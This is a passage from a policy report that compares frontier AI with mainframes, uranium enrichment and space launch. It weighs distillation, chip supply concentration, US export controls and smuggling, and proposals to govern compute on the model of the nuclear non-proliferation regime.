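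One possible reason is that the estimate for GPT-5 is badly wrong, or that public tests overstate Kimi K2.5's ability. Another is that open developers learn from one another. GLM-5.2, for example, uses a technique from DeepSeek that reduces the computation a model needs for long texts. Methods can spread quickly among followers this way even if the leaders publish nothing.

Followers may also learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. According to Tom's Hardware, many people in the industry believe Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on distillation, though several of those laboratories deny it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker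 at hacking than at other tasks. A follower can copy only the answers it can get from the leader's model, and developers of closed models block many requests for help with cyberattacks.

In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and other developers hide the intermediate reasoning that makes a model's answers most useful for training. If followers depend on distillation, these defences should make them fall further behind over the next few model releases. If they stay only a few months behind, their own research is probably better than their critics assume. Distillation alone could not put a follower ahead, because it requires a better model to learn from.

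## How closely does frontier AI resemble the three cases?

Computers, enrichment and launch had different outcomes because different causes acted on each. Frontier AI shares some causes with each of them but does not closely match any. The table compares seven causes, using evidence from 2025 and 2026 for AI.

| Cause | Mainframes | Enrichment | Launch | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper method at smaller scale | Yes: the microprocessor | Yes: the centrifuge | No: reuse pays only with many flights | Not for the best models (uncertain) |
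| Demand for small versions | Very strong | Weak for reactor fuel, strong for a first bomb | Strong for small satellites, weak for small rockets | Strong |
| Cost advantages from volume | Strong for big machines, later for chips | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Customer lock-in | Strong | Moderate: long contracts | Weak | Weak for models, stronger for chips (uncertain) |
| Few suppliers of a key input | No | Partly: one maker supplies most Western centrifuges | No: SpaceX builds most of its own parts | Yes, more than in the other three |
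| State restraint | None | Strong | Some | Little (uncertain) |
| Ease of copying | Moderate | Designs easy, plants hard | Hard | Finished models very easy, training harder |

### Cheaper methods and small versions

The microprocessor and the centrifuge each let a small producer make something useful at a cost it could afford. AI training methods have also improved quickly, but so far they have made older abilities cheap without letting a small developer train the best current model. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have had strong reasons to look for a method that would let a small developer do this, because they are short of chips. Yet their engineers say a lack of computing capacity has repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The entry is uncertain because a new method can arrive suddenly.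 Union Carbide's small team, for example, had a working centrifuge cascade within 15 months.

Demand for small versions is easier to judge. Much of the work that people give to AI does not need the best model, just as most office work never needed a mainframe. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese industry as a whole cares more about efficient models and wide adoption than about reaching human-level intelligence first, partly because it is short of chips and capital. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts expect demand for affordable AI services to speed the switch to Chinese chips. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a reason to present a shortage as an opportunity, but customers outside China also buy cheap models in large numbers.

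### Volume and lock-in

A developer that spends $1 billion training a model has to recover $100 from each customer if it has ten million customers, and $1 if it has a billion. Moggi adds that companies gain by owning several layers of the business, from chips to applications.

These advantages depend on having enough chips to serve customers. For a company that is short of chips, more customers can be a burden. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the updated model. In November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents its chatbot would read, to keep more computing capacity for training.

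Customers can change models more easily than mainframe owners could change computers, since they give models most of their instructions in ordinary language. But Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that suppliers still have power over companies that build products on rented models, because the supplier's model does much of the product's reasoning, whereas companies that rented Amazon's servers ran their own programs on them. The supplier can also see which products are succeeding and launch a competing one.

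That puts the customer in a weak position, but it can still switch developers while several offer similar models. The entry is uncertain because companies have only begun to build AI into procedures that would be expensive to change. Such investments kept banks and insurers on their mainframes for decades.

Lock-in already looks stronger for chips. Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. One likely reason is that common machine-learning software supports Nvidia's hardware better than it supports Chinese hardware. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, mainly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which will test whether a leading developer can switch.

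### Restraint and copying

Many governments that could have enriched uranium chose not to. There is little sign of similar restraint in AI, but it is hard to observe because few governments could pay for a frontier model today, and a country that cannot train one is not showing restraint. The United States and China clearly can, and both continue to develop them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes a scholar who advises the Chinese government and sees American restrictions as giving China time to build its own industry. Several other rich countries could probably afford a frontier model if they made it a national priority, and it is unclear how far they have held back by choice.

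A finished model is easier to copy than a computer, a centrifuge plant or a rocket. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it in hours, whereas Pakistan needed years to turn stolen Dutch designs into an enrichment plant. The ability to train a model is harder to copy, though distillation from a better model copies some of the results. Tao relays a CNBC report that limits on distillation and tighter access to chips could widen the gap between the leading Chinese and American models through 2027. A wider gap would suggest that copying had helped to keep it small, but the effect of the distillation limits would be hard to separate from that of tighter chip access.

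### Who makes AI chips

None of the three earlier technologies depended so heavily on something so few companies could make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but relies on others to manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with explanatory notes. That share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, on which uranium enrichment scores about 3,000.

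TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international agreement on AI, notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

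### Why so few chipmakers remain

In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors of the day. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can, and TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Each generation has finer circuits, which take more steps and more expensive machines to produce. A single EUV machine costs roughly $200 million. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion, up from one or two billion around 2000.

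Suppose a factory can process 480,000 wafers a year, each a silicon disc on which many chips are made at once, and stays at the leading edge for five years. If the factory cost $2 billion to build, the construction cost comes to about $830 a wafer when it runs full and $1,670 when it runs half empty. At $20 billion, the figures are $8,300 and $16,700. Having too few customers to fill the factory now adds $8,300 to the cost of each wafer instead of $830, which a company with a small share of the market can no longer absorb.

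IBM, which had made its own chips since the 1960s, agreed in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its factories. GlobalFoundries gave up trying to make the next generation of chips in 2018. Similarly, ASML's competitors Nikon and Canon had sold earlier kinds of chip-printing machine, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. ASML took about two decades to develop one, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the work.

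Chip design has remained less concentrated than chip manufacturing. TSMC has made chips to other companies' designs since 1987, so Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon can design AI chips without owning a factory. Their combined orders keep TSMC's factories full, which makes it even harder for another manufacturer to match its costs.

The centrifuge made uranium enrichment practical in a small plant, whereas each new chipmaking process needed a larger and more expensive factory than the last. Demand for chips grew enormously, but the minimum efficient scale grew faster, so the number of leading producers fell.

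### Large airliners

Large airliners show how long such a market can stay concentrated. In the 1970s airlines could buy wide-bodied jets from Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and the new European company Airbus. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on its only jet airliner and left the market in the early 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Airlines now carry more than ten times as many passengers as in 1970, but Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large jets.

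Patient governments can add a producer to a market like this. Airbus, which European states supported from the start, took about 30 years to match Boeing's sales. China's state-owned COMAC put its first large jet into service in 2023, 15 years after the company was founded. The jet still needs Western engines, and in 2025 the US government suspended exports of engine technology to COMAC for several weeks.

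### Export controls and China's supply

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules, because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the limits. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from importing it. At the end of 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

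Despite the approval, Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200 chips to China. The Straits Times reports that Beijing withheld permission for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong, so part of China's shortage is its own government's choice.

Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting computing capacity in other countries, which American rules generally allowed, and by buying smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, an American research group cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, estimates that foreign data centres supplied 24% of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another 22%.

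Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.) The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from indictments and news reports of missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by what each probably sold. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling went unnoticed.

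Trade records support the view that smuggling is substantial. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled computing capacity is roughly a third of China's total. The share falls to about a quarter if China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the figure in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That figure includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

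Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, data centres outside the United States need a licence to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and exporters need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries. The rule can cut off rented capacity at once, whereas smuggled chips already in China will keep working. Its greatest effect may be to limit the growth of renting. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' rented capacity abroad to rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

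The first effects appeared within days. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might build fewer data centres. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to lease capacity in Indonesia. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it until 2027. Companies have an interest in blaming delays on Washington, but Moonshot's abandoned deal and bankers' decision to pause work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia suggest that the rule has had a real effect.

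China's own factories cannot fill the gap soon. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's output that year will be only 1 or 2% of American production of AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a hundred times 1 or 2% would match or exceed American production in 2026. Both could be right only if Nvidia grew extremely fast or Huawei's starting output were much lower.

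SemiAnalysis, a research company, is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It calculates that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. But SMIC has other customers and already runs at 98% of capacity, and each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. American rules and pressure on allies keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. This should have a longer effect than a ban on chips, because chips become outdated within a few years, while a country with the machines can keep making new ones.

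The controls have probably slowed China's leading developers, though they also encouraged smuggling and gave Huawei a protected market. India responded to earlier American controls on supercomputers by building its own machines. China has far more money and engineers than India had, but it has to master a much harder manufacturing process.

### Is AI training like enriching uranium?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online in July 2025) argues that AI training resembles uranium enrichment because each needs an input that is hard to produce and that governments could therefore control. Reactors and bombs need uranium, and frontier models need advanced chips. Belfield thinks the chips may be easier to control. Each item on the main international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many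 steps in making AI chips are each handled by a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few friendly governments would have to agree.

He proposes using this control the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses nuclear trade. An international agency would set safety rules for frontier AI and check that countries followed them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that passed these checks. A country could not easily prepare for a cut-off by stockpiling chips, because it would need newer ones to stay competitive. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* makes a similar case by comparing computing power with oil and steel.

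The comparison works better if chips stand for centrifuges instead of uranium. A chip performs calculations as a centrifuge separates isotopes, and neither is used up in the process. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. The biggest difference is that a developer can copy a model as often as it likes, while a kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains frontier models, but not who holds them after a leak or a public release. Belfield himself wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

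Running a copied model still requires chips. A country with few chips could use the model, but not for millions of people at once, so controlling chips is still somewhat useful after a leak. It helps less against a small group that needs the model for only one harmful task.

Private companies also lead AI development, while governments own most of the world's enrichment capacity. This could make control easier, because Belfield's system would have to supervise only five to ten very large companies. But those companies want to sell as much as they can. Reuters reports that Nvidia has built software that can verify which country a chip is in, yet opposes a bill that would require such checks. Washington's repeated policy changes on the H20 and H200 also show how commercial interests can conflict with security.

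AI has far more uses than enriched uranium, which serves mainly as fuel or in weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* correctly argues that officials can easily tell AI chips from those in phones, so a ban on AI chips need not disrupt the rest of the electronics industry. But the same AI chip can train a dangerous model or run one that answers questions for a hospital, so a ban would deny a country useful services as well as dangerous ones.

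AI methods also change much faster than enrichment methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) accepts that better training methods would soon make any fixed limit on computing out of date, and proposes that experts revise the limit regularly. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the limit would have to fall to an eighth within two years to keep blocking that ability. As the limit falls, it covers more developers, and the system becomes harder to run. Smuggling also gets easier when a developer needs fewer chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

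Frontier training is currently much easier to detect than centrifuge enrichment. Belfield's example of a large AI data centre draws 960 megawatts, more than 2,000 times as much as a modern centrifuge hall with the capacity of K-25, the wartime diffusion plant. *How to Catch a GPU* says that a country could not secretly build a factory for frontier chips because it would be too large and complex. Frontier AI is therefore closer to enrichment in 1945 than to enrichment after the centrifuge. If someone found a way to train frontier models on small or widely scattered groups of chips, the comparison would give much less support to controls, and Belfield says that his proposals would also lose much of their appeal.

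His judgement of smuggling has held up less well. He wrote that most assessments found it small and insignificant, but Epoch AI later estimated that it was one of China's main sources of computing power. The smuggling shows that having few manufacturers is not enough when thousands of traders can resell their products. A treaty might still work, because it could include tracking that the export controls lacked.

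### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

The comparison with enrichment is part of a larger literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then looked for more in the references of those she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, examined a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

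The 43 works use the analogy for very different purposes. Some study the 1940s to see how scientists and governments first responded to a dangerous technology. Others cover great-power rivalry, international agencies and treaties, or domestic safety rules for companies. Hatz notes that early studies often examined the invention of the bomb, while more recent ones examine later arrangements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may be changing faster than researchers can study it.

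Hatz accepts most of the usual objections to the analogy, including that AI is software, that companies lead its development and that governments disagree about its dangers. But she argues that the analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, for example as a source of concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, a state hesitates to seek dominance through superintelligent AI because its rivals could sabotage the project.

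The analogy also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. One work concludes that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. Hatz thinks even a failed proposal can be useful, because ambitious ideas for AI are easier to discuss when statesmen have taken international control seriously before.

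She makes a good case that nuclear history can help people think of policies and spot their weaknesses. It is less useful for forecasting how many developers will be able to build frontier AI, because a forecast depends on whether the same causes are present. Her method also favours the analogy, because it would have excluded from the 43 works any that dismissed the analogy in a few pages without studying a nuclear case. We therefore cannot tell from the review how often the analogy has misled people.

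### What three chosen cases cannot show

Mainframes, enrichment and spaceflight are not a random sample of expensive technologies. They are famous and well documented, with neatly contrasting outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, describes a similar problem in a post about patterns in past inventions. The post's examples came largely from a search for sudden jumps in progress, and it favoured technologies with clear measurements. Its author gave about a 50% chance that at least one of its four patterns was mostly wrong. A reader objected that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed more gradually and might be better guides to AI.

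The lessons for frontier AI depend on which technologies are chosen for comparison. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today, so a forecaster who picked that case would expect AI to spread rapidly. One who picked supersonic airliners would expect it to disappear, since only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers and the last retired in 2003. Kshirsagar compares AI with railways, electricity and telecommunications, and asks who received the benefits rather than who could build the networks. Including chipmaking and large airliners doesn't balance this report's selection, because they were chosen as examples of growing concentration.

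Each outcome also had several causes that acted together. SpaceX gained its lead through reusable rockets, government contracts, its own satellite network and the slow progress of its rivals. Nobody can rerun history without one of these causes to see how much it mattered. Seven causes that can each be present or absent give 128 combinations, and three cases cover at most three.

Even the three cases are not fully independent. Cold War spending by the United States and the Soviet Union shaped all of them, and American nuclear laboratories were among the first customers for the fastest computers. Any cause the three cases seem to share may partly reflect that background, and today's private AI companies work under different conditions.

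For the same reasons, counting the rows where AI matches each column would be misleading. Enrichment and mainframes both gained a cheaper method that worked at a smaller scale, but political restraint kept enrichment rare, while computers spread to almost everyone. In AI, the ease of copying finished models could outweigh several causes that favour concentration, or the shortage of chips could limit what people can do with the copies.
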